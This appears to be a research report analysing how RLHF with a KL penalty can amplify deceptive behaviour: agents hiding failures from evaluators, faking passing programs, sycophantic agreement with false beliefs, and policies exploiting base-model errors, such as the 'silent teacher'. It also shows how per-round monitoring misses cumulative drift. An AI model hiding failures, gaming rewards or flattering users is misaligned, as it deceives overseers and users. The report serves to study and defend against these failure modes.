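As before, the base model stops 50% of the time, logs openly 49% of the time and hides errors 1% of the time. Half of all CUDA installations fail. The model therefore produces a silent log by stopping with probability 0.50 and by hiding a failure with probability 0.005, so about 1% of silent logs (0.0099) come from a hidden failure. If the evaluator knows this and r = 1, the silent log has an observed return of 1 − 0.0099 × 6 ≈ 0.94.

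Stopping always leaves a silent log, so its average observed return is also 0.94. Hiding errors leaves a silent log half the time and produces a success worth 11 the other half, for an average of 5.97. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of hiding relative to stopping by exp(5.97 − 0.94) ≈ 153. The odds that a silent log conceals a failure rise by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1.53. That is a probability of about 60%, while the evaluator still believes it is 1%. The actual probability is 11% at β = 2 and 99.6% at β = 0.5.

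Hidden failures become more common because they come from the same plan as some of the successes. When the evaluator rewards those successes, the assistant chooses the plan more often, which produces more of both. Stopping never leads to a success, so rewarding successes does not make it more common.

At β = 1, the observed return is 3.80 and the true return is 3.26, so the evaluator, who was right about the base model, now overestimates the policy's return by 0.54. The true return is still higher than the base model's 2.25, but training is no longer guaranteed to raise it. If the deduction for hiding errors is 40 and the evaluator is again right about the base model, training at β = 1 lowers the true return from 2.05 to 0.22 and raises the observed return to 3.74.

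Reweighting each sequence of states by its own observed return would preserve the mix, but no policy could produce the resulting distribution, which at β = 1 would require CUDA installations with open logging to fail only about three times in ten million. The KL penalty reflects this limit because, as *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, it reduces to a penalty on each action when both policies act in the same environment.

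A language model that writes a single answer makes all the random choices itself, one word or word fragment at a time. For any one prompt, the penalised optimum therefore keeps the reference model's proportions among answers that look the same to the evaluator, however long they are. The same is true of an agent whose actions always have the same results. It is generally not true of an agent that depends on networks, other people's software or anything else that sometimes fails for reasons outside the agent's control.

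### When chance decides the task

Chance can also affect an episode before the policy acts. Lang and colleagues give an example in which RLHF without a penalty produces a policy that hides an unlucky start. Each episode starts at random in state a, b or c, and the evaluator can't distinguish a from b. From b, the episode always moves to c. From a, the policy can go straight to c, which looks the same as starting in b, or pass through b first, which reveals that the episode started in a.

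Suppose that a is worth −10, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0, and that episodes start in a and b 40% of the time each. From a, the base model takes the concealing route straight to c 10% of the time and otherwise takes the revealing route through b, which is better because it adds 1 to the return. An evaluator with correct beliefs about the base model thinks that one in eleven of the ambiguous episodes, which could have started in a or b, started in a. This gives those episodes an observed return of 0, compared with −9 for the revealing route. At β = 2, the policy takes the concealing route 91% of the time. It cannot change how often episodes start in b, so the share of ambiguous episodes that started in a rises to 48%. True return falls from −3.24 under the base model to −3.56.

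A language model's prompt acts as the starting state, so the same problem can arise with single text answers. Suppose half of all tasks are like the easy coding task above and half are like the hard one, and the evaluator can't tell which is which. Overall, 16% of the base model's passing programs are fakes, and an evaluator who knows this values every pass at 0.69. Training leaves the share of fakes at 5% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones, but it increases the number of passes much more on hard tasks, where there was more room for improvement, so the overall share of fakes rises to 43% as β goes to zero. The average true return rises from 0.24 in the base model to 0.29 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.21 at β = 0.2 and approaches 0.15 as β goes to zero.

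The evaluator is protected from this only if it is right about each task, or at least about each group of tasks that the base model fakes at the same rate. An accurate overall figure for the model is not enough.

Stroebl and colleagues found a similar effect in resampling. They gave a correct program a value of 1, deducted a set amount for a wrong program that passed the tests, and allowed up to 200 attempts per task. Even with no deduction for computation, the best limit was often fewer than 10 attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. For weak models and large deductions for wrong programs, the best limit could be zero.

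### Other conditions

The proofs also assume that each output always looks the same to the evaluator. Spot checks break this assumption, but even occasional ones can be very effective against fakes when the penalty is weak. Suppose that on the easy task the evaluator inspects one passing program in ten and recognises every fake it inspects. Real solutions then have an average observed return of 0.91 and fakes 0.71. Because observations are random, the learned reward gap is not exactly the difference between these averages, but it is close to 0.2. At β = 0.1, this gap reduces fakes from 5% of passing programs to less than 1%.

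The learned reward must also be exactly equal for outputs that look alike to the evaluator. The reward model receives the whole program even when the evaluator saw only the test results, so with limited data it may learn a small accidental preference. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.07, which corresponds to a 52–48 preference, doubles the odds of the higher-reward kind. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

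Such a preference might favour honest programs if the evaluators also read the code. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones were less readable, for every model and by every measure of quality. For example, these programs followed naming conventions less closely. But a model that fakes deliberately could learn to write tidier code.

Some training methods deliberately change the mix of outputs. To make outputs more varied, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that every output above a chosen quality threshold becomes equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments, this improved the quality and diversity of outputs from language models and from models that generate molecules. But if evaluators can't recognise fakes, the method would make rare fakes more likely along with rare honest solutions. If the easy task had one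 real solution and one fake, fakes would increase from 5% of passing programs to 50%.

Finally, training must reach the exact optimum, and a weak penalty does little to enforce the mix. On the easy task at β = 0.01, a policy that always fakes has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the optimum, so it scores only about 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 below the best possible score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes how policies trained to maximise expected return routinely settle on a few of several comparably good outcomes, and attributes this to the objective itself. If a weakly penalised policy settled on one kind of passing program, its rate of faking could be far above or below the base model's.

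## What the base model contributes

The KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base model, so its effect on deception depends on how often the base model already deceives. On several tests, open models gave sycophantic answers more than half the time before preference training began. A base model that rarely deceives offers some protection, but that protection fails if the penalty is weak enough. It also fails under a strong penalty if developers keep replacing the base model with the latest trained one. The derivations and worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

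### A class of outputs, not a single string

The base probability of deception, p, is the probability that the base model responds deceptively to a given prompt, summed over all deceptive responses. For example, a model can endorse a user's false claim in many different wordings, and p includes the probability of each one.

Suppose a typical answer has 200 tokens (words or word fragments), and the base model gives each token a probability of about 37%, or e⁻¹. That exact answer then has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, roughly one in 10⁸⁷. But if the model opens with some version of "you're right" 10% of the time and then elaborates, those answers have a total probability p of 10%, spread over about 10⁸⁶ different answers.

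A policy's KL divergence from the base model depends on the class of answers it shifts towards. A policy that always endorses the claim, but keeps the base model's relative probabilities among endorsing answers, has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats, however long the answers are. A policy that always gives one particular 200-token answer has a divergence of 200 nats.

A low enough β makes even that single answer likely. By the earlier formula for a constant reward gap δ, an output with base probability q receives at least half of the probability once δ/β reaches ln[(1 − q)/q]. For a rare output, this threshold is approximately its log-improbability, ln(1/q). With a 99–1 preference, δ is 4.6, so the 200-token answer reaches half of the probability when β falls to 0.023. If all the endorsing answers share that advantage, together they reach half at β = 2.1. Repetitive text is also less improbable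 than its length suggests, because a language model soon predicts the repetition and each further token adds little to the log-improbability.

A small change in a benchmark score is weak evidence of a small reward gap, because benchmarks usually average over prompts. If training multiplied the odds of the measured behaviour by 7.4 (e²) on every prompt, a score of 50% would rise to 88% if the initial probability was 50% on every prompt, but only to 53% if it was 99% on half the prompts and 1% on the rest.

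### Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers disagree about whether models are sycophantic before any fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

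Some developers now publish a checkpoint from every stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used these to test three small open models on three benchmarks:

- In the opinion test, which comes from Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.
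- In the pushback test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then disputes the answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites a source. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In the social test, users ask for advice or describe a personal conflict. Another language model judges whether the reply validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should challenge.

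| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned (base model) | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
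| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

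When the base model is this sycophantic, a strong KL penalty keeps the trained policy sycophantic. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief 91.8% of the time on every prompt, and evaluators prefer a correction by 60 to 40. The optimal policy still agrees 88% of the time at β = 1, compared with 16% at β = 0.1.

Preference data may still contribute to sycophancy. Tülu's rate of agreement on the opinion test rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubles the odds of agreement and nearly halves the rate of disagreement. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly training examples activate an internal direction that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, preferred answers activate it more than rejected ones. Fine-tuning examples activate it about as much as preference examples do, but the models are trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

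### Agreeing with a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model lineages multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each option. In every pretrained model, the claim made the named option more likely, and a professor's claim generally had more effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of the effect came from just mentioning the option.

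The tendency to give in to an objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every later checkpoint abandoned them more often than the pretrained model it came from. The rate rose at each stage in OLMo 2, but in Tülu 3 it was highest in the fine-tuned checkpoint and preference training reduced it.

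Two things could explain the high pushback scores of pretrained models in the table, which seem to conflict with these results. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that offered arguments and citations, and pretrained models also change their answers for no apparent reason. To control for these unexplained changes, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, inserted a verdict on a moral question as the model's own first answer. They then compared its response to an opposing opinion with its response to a neutral remark. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the inserted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

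With that control, an opposing opinion still changed many verdicts before post-training in most of the 30 lineages that Huang and Cai followed. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra rate at which the model abandoned its verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Post-training raised the rate in some lineages and lowered it in others, by a median of 11 points.

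Training changes which questions a model gives in on more than it changes how often the model gives in on average. In the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, the model's behaviour without pressure left some of the variation between questions unexplained. The fine-tuned checkpoint predicted 53% of that remaining variation, and the preference-trained checkpoint predicted 92%. At the penalised optimum, training adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds for each question. If pressure changed that gap equally on every question, the fine-tuned checkpoint's pattern would have carried over unchanged. Either the effect on the gap varied or training did not reach the optimum, so a developer who knew only the average base rate could not have predicted which questions the final model would give in on.

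### Deception and pretraining data

Fewer studies measure deception before preference training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model had a deception rate of 21% before further training. The rate rose to between 23% and 25% after fine-tuning or DPO aimed at business goals, and fell to 17% or 18% after training aimed at honesty. Both changes are small compared with the starting rate.

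Some of the mechanisms for deception may form in pretraining. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contribute most to sycophancy with those that contribute most to lying. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without fine-tuning, the two top-15 lists shared 7 heads, about ten times as many as expected by chance. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, but the proportion of shared heads barely changed. This suggests that a model can keep the mechanism for a behaviour it rarely shows, though the overlap does not measure p.

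Developers can also change the base rate by changing the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned. The scenarios covered deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and related risks.

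A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%, while adding similar material about misaligned systems raised it to 51%. The positive material also helped on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

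Part of the difference remained after fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive material. But the model trained on more text about misaligned systems also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a worse pretrained model does not always lead to a worse final one.

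A fall in the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9% lowers the log-odds by 2.1. If evaluators preferred the misaligned action by 60 to 40 on every question, training the improved model with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.19 would bring the rate back to 45%.

### Does a confident base model resist training?

The factor p(1 − p) led Shapira and colleagues to remark that a confident base model barely moves, but the normalising constant can cancel this factor, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example. With a constant reward gap δ and M = exp(δ/β), the change is

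p_β − p = p(1 − p)(M − 1) / [1 + p(M − 1)].

The change is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) only when pM is far below 1. When pM is far above 1, nearly all outputs are deceptive.

| Base rate p | p(1 − p) | Trained rate, δ/β = 1 | Trained rate, δ/β = 5 | Trained rate, δ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 73% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 23% | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
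| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at a base rate of 50%, but the base rate that moves furthest is lower. Setting the derivative of p_β − p to zero gives

M / [1 + p(M − 1)]² = 1, so p = 1/(1 + √M).

At δ/β = 10, training causes the largest increase in probability for behaviour that the base model produces 0.67% of the time, raising it to 99.3%. Under a weak penalty, training therefore has its largest effect on behaviour that a developer might have dismissed as rare.

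The remark by Shapira and colleagues also assumes that the model's confidence does not depend on what the user believes, which is false of many models. Yao and colleagues let OLMo 2 answer a question correctly and then had the user reply, "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. On the fifth of questions where the model had originally been most certain, it switched to X every time, at every stage from fine-tuning onwards, so X went from very unlikely to the most likely answer. Developers who want to know p therefore need to measure it on prompts that contain the pressure, because confidence on the plain question is a poor guide to p.

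### Why an imitator cannot rule out unfamiliar behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training a base model to predict trustworthy people, however accurately, cannot ensure that p is negligible in unfamiliar situations.

Their argument begins with the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose that trusted people never deceive, and that a model imitating them does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the model, which predictive training minimises, is only −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats, so the model is nearly perfect by that measure. The divergence from a policy that always deceives to the model is 4.6 nats, but to the people it is infinite. A KL penalty that keeps a policy close to the model therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the people.

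Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, ξ, based on Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence, assigns a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Here, the sequence consists of actions and observations, and trusted people chose the early actions.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent's first chance to act unobserved, and suppose that it happens now. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, h the history so far, and v any level of expected utility below the maximum, with ξ also predicting the environment. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Theorem 1 states that some policy π achieves more than v with

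KL(π‖ξ) < Δ/log 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))

and d is a constant. The proof has these steps:

1. Take a program that searches for a policy worth more than v. Call the policy it finds π.
2. For every hypothesis ν about the trusted people, construct another that agrees with ν until E happens and follows π afterwards. Its program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
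3. Before E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions. No amount of data from that period can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability therefore follows π. The divergence of π from ξ is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, which is slightly tighter than the printed bound.

The bound does not depend on how the trusted people behaved or on the amount of training data. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

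For a penalised objective, the theorem implies that switching to π incurs a total penalty of at most 0.69βΔ over the agent's lifetime. If Δ were 30 bits and β were 0.1, this bound would be about 2.1 units of reward. An agent that gained 0.01 per step from the switch would make up for a penalty of that size after about 210 steps. The reward from a lasting deception grows with the length of the task, so it can exceed this fixed bound if the task is long enough.

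How much this matters in practice depends on Δ, which nobody has calculated for a real system. If Δ were 10,000 bits, the theorem would allow a penalty of hundreds of units at the same β. Cohen and colleagues say that d is small and that a sum of rewards is a simple utility function, but that the last term is harder to interpret. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but they consider it a warning about increasingly careful predictors, since the problem comes from reasonable uncertainty about new situations.

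### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, played the student and also served as the base model. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on a classifier's score of how positive the reply was.

The researchers had trouble tuning a constant penalty. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty made little difference, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

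With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its KL allowance on the first few turns, after which the base model predicted more silence. With the 10-nat cap, it managed the same strategy only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

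If a policy always produces outputs from a class that the base model produces with probability p, its KL divergence from the base model is at least ln(1/p). A 10-nat cap therefore allows such a policy only if p is at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited that error.

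The experiment shows that an agent can adopt a simple, unwanted strategy while diverging only modestly from the base model. It does not show deception, and the agent faced no unprecedented event of the kind in the theorem. The researchers note that optimality is not the reason silence is simple, so the experiment does not test their claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

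Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. The model keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model requests help from a person.

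If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. A policy's divergence from the people is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. With suitable settings, the true description stays in the set with high probability, and the imitator requests help less and less often.

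Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator, and an agent tied to it might have to stop and ask at inconvenient times. The imitator also protects only against behaviour that the trusted people avoid. People flatter one another and sometimes hide their failures, so even a perfect imitator of ordinary people would have a positive probability p of doing each.

### Replacing the base model between rounds

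So far, the base model has stayed fixed. Developers could instead train in rounds and measure each round's drift from the model that the previous round produced. With the same reward and penalty coefficient, and exact optimisation, the first round gives π₁ proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). The second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β).

If training runs for k rounds with the same reward, and each round is penalised against the previous round's model, the result is the same as the penalised optimum for a single round with coefficient β/k. If the base model hides failures 1% of the time, the preference for hiding them is 60–40, and β = 1, one round raises the rate of hiding to 1.5%. Ten rounds raise it to 37% and twenty to 97%. A single round would reach 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05.

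Monitoring each round separately would not reveal the problem. In each of the first ten rounds, the policy's KL divergence from that round's starting point is at most 0.02 nats, and the ten divergences sum to about 0.08 nats. The final policy's divergence from the original base model is 1.04 nats, because the KL divergence between two endpoints can exceed the sum of the divergences between the steps.

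If the reward or coefficient changes between rounds, each round adds its reward divided by its coefficient to the exponent, so the evaluators' earlier mistakes still affect the model after they have been corrected. Suppose after ten rounds the evaluators discover the hidden failures and start preferring honest reports by 60 to 40. An eleventh round reduces hiding only from 37% to 28%, and returning to 1% takes ten corrected rounds. If the developers had kept the original base model as the reference, the first corrected round would have reduced hiding to 0.7%.

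Training on another model's outputs can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues note that a sizable part of the fine-tuning data for their open models came from frontier models that had already undergone preference training. If fine-tuning reproduced such a model exactly, the new base model would be the old penalised optimum, and preference training with the same reward would be a second round. The rates in the fine-tuned column of the table may therefore partly reflect earlier preference training, but the available data are not enough to determine how much.

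## Flattery: from biased comparisons to a sycophantic optimum

In the CUDA example, the evaluator rewarded a failure because the log did not show it. Flattery can earn rewards even when the evaluator sees everything. Someone who thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise can read two complete answers and prefer the one that agrees with that belief.

Shapira and colleagues trace this preference from evaluators' choices to the reward model and then to the policy. Under a strong KL penalty, training makes agreement with a false belief more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of test prompts. Developers could prevent the increase by subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing answers, but that amount depends on β, and they would need to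 detect agreement reliably. The worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

### Measuring sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues give each answer y to a prompt x an agreement score A(x, y) between 0 and 1. The score measures how strongly the answer endorses the user's *stance*, which is the belief that the prompt states or implies. A user who asks why experts lie about climate change has implied a stance without stating it. The sycophancy of a policy is its average agreement score on prompts with a false stance:

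S(π) = average of E_π[A(x, y)] over false-stance prompts x.

The measure is meant to exclude plain errors, which a model makes even when the user expresses no view, but a model that happens to make the same mistake as the user would also score 1. From here on, A is either 0 or 1, so S is the rate at which the policy agrees with false beliefs.

### Why nothing needs to be hidden

An evaluator who shares the user's false belief will think an answer that agrees with it is correct. Lang and Forré's model covers this case because it allows for evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it. The answer's observed return is higher than its true return, and the evaluator would choose correctly with better information.

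Another evaluator may know that the answer is false and still prefer it because it is kinder to the user. This evaluator does not overestimate the answer, and more information would not change the choice. Lang and colleagues assume that choices reflect what the evaluator values, apart from random noise and mistaken beliefs, so the flattering answer would count as the better one in their model. To call it a failure, one must assume that the evaluator would, on reflection, want something different from an assistant.

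The penalised optimum depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so it is the same in both cases. Shapira and colleagues' analysis therefore doesn't require a theory of what evaluators see or believe.

### The mean reward gap

For a given false-stance prompt, let p be the base model's rate of agreement, r_A the average reward of its agreeing answers, and r_C the average reward of its correcting answers. The *mean reward gap* is Δ = r_A − r_C.

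Because A is 0 or 1, its covariance with the reward is p(1 − p)Δ, so under a strong penalty

p_β − p ≈ p(1 − p)Δ/β.

Only Δ can be negative here, so its sign determines the direction of the change. Theorem 2 of Shapira and colleagues extends this to a set of prompts. If the covariance is positive on average, training increases sycophancy at every β above some threshold, which the theorem does not give.

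An average over prompts can hide large changes on some of them. Suppose the base model agrees with false beliefs 10% of the time on every prompt. Agreeing earns a reward 1 higher than correcting on 35% of prompts, and 1 lower on the rest. The average covariance between agreement and reward is negative, so a strong penalty reduces sycophancy slightly, to 9.5% at β = 2. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches always agreeing on the 35% and never agreeing on the rest. Overall sycophancy rises to 10.7% at β = 1, 16.7% at β = 0.5 and 33% at β = 0.2. If the base model had agreed half the time, training would instead have reduced sycophancy towards 35%.

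### Only mixed pairs create the gap

A *mixed pair* consists of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Let P be the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the *mixed-pair bias* is

B = average of log[P/(1 − P)],

where the average is over mixed pairs drawn from the base model. Theorem 4 states that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the evaluators correctly, then with unlimited data Δ is positive exactly when B is. The proof shows that the two are equal. For each pair, the log-odds of preference equal the difference between the two learned rewards, and averaging these differences gives r_A − r_C.

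In this idealised setting, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one determine the reward gap between the two groups. Raising the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount would not change the predicted result of comparing two agreeing answers or two correcting ones.

B can be positive even if evaluators favour neither side of a debate, because they may prefer answers that agree with the user whichever side the user takes. The reward model will then learn to reward agreement itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, stresses that the direction of the effect in these results depends on bias in the comparisons, so they do not show that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

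### When rare objections outweigh mild approval

B averages log-odds, so it can be negative even if evaluators choose the agreeing answer more often than not. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers are harmless, and that evaluators prefer them to a correction by 60 to 40. The other 10% are absurd or dangerous, and evaluators prefer the correction by 99 to 1. Evaluators then choose the agreeing answer in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 54% of mixed pairs. But the bias is

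B = 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.09,

so agreeing answers have the lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same can happen however close the agreeing answers' win rate is to 100%.

The negative gap offers very little protection here. If the base model agrees 10% of the time, training reduces agreement only when β is above about 10.5, and never by more than about 0.02 percentage points. With a weaker penalty, the policy avoids the absurd answers but produces more of the harmless-looking ones, and at β = 1 it agrees 13% of the time. The sign of the mean gap determines whether agreement rises or falls under a strong enough penalty, but the penalty required can be so strong that training hardly changes anything.

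### Preferences that no single reward can fit

Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer one reward and so cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. Evaluators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. The mixed-pair bias is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting rewards are on average 0.07 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

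Theorem 5 limits how misleading B can be. Suppose that on mixed pairs the true and fitted preference probabilities all lie between c and 1 − c, where c is now a number below one half, and that they differ by ε on average. Then

Δ ≥ B − ε/[c(1 − c)].

This follows because, within that range, the log-odds change by at most 1/[c(1 − c)] times the change in probability. If all probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is 2 percentage points, B can overstate the gap by at most 0.125. A uniform 55–45 preference for agreement, which gives a B of 0.20, would then guarantee a positive gap. If probabilities can range from 1% to 99%, the same error raises this limit to 2.0, and only a preference of about 88 to 12 or stronger would guarantee one.

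### Do people prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because evaluators find agreement more supportive or share the user's false belief.

If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this *author-coupled* labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent evaluators. Suppose that 30% of people hold a false belief and choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 90% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. Independent evaluators would then choose agreement 41% of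 the time. But the users who state the belief all hold it, so they would choose agreement 90% of the time. If the model initially agrees 10% of the time, training at β = 0.5 would reduce that to 5% with independent evaluators' labels and raise it to 90% with the users' own.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure agreement in three sets of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers most often tied on agreement. Among the remaining pairs, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

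These figures include cases where the user was right. For false or unacceptable moral claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, its win rate was 2.3 points below its loss rate. This pattern is compatible with the author-coupling conjecture, but it does not isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

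### Replacing human evaluators

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which might avoid human biases. However, AI judges can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because judges applying them were likely to favour sycophancy. One set of criteria rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

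They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with these criteria, and separately with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and the others in 36.9%. The model trained to show the values had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

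A written rule against sycophancy may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which was following a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often learned rewards favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a test set built by Sharma and colleagues. Most came from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two collections of factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Each combination of prompt type and source had 254 to 1,000 prompts.

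For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones by giving a language model different system instructions. They repeated this with two language models so that the results would not depend on a single model. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. This share does not measure how large the gaps were, and a small gap has little effect unless β is also small. The two sets of answers may also have differed in style, since an answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment. In one of the listed prompt types, the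 user suggests the correct answer. Any such prompts counted in the total would raise the share without showing sycophancy.

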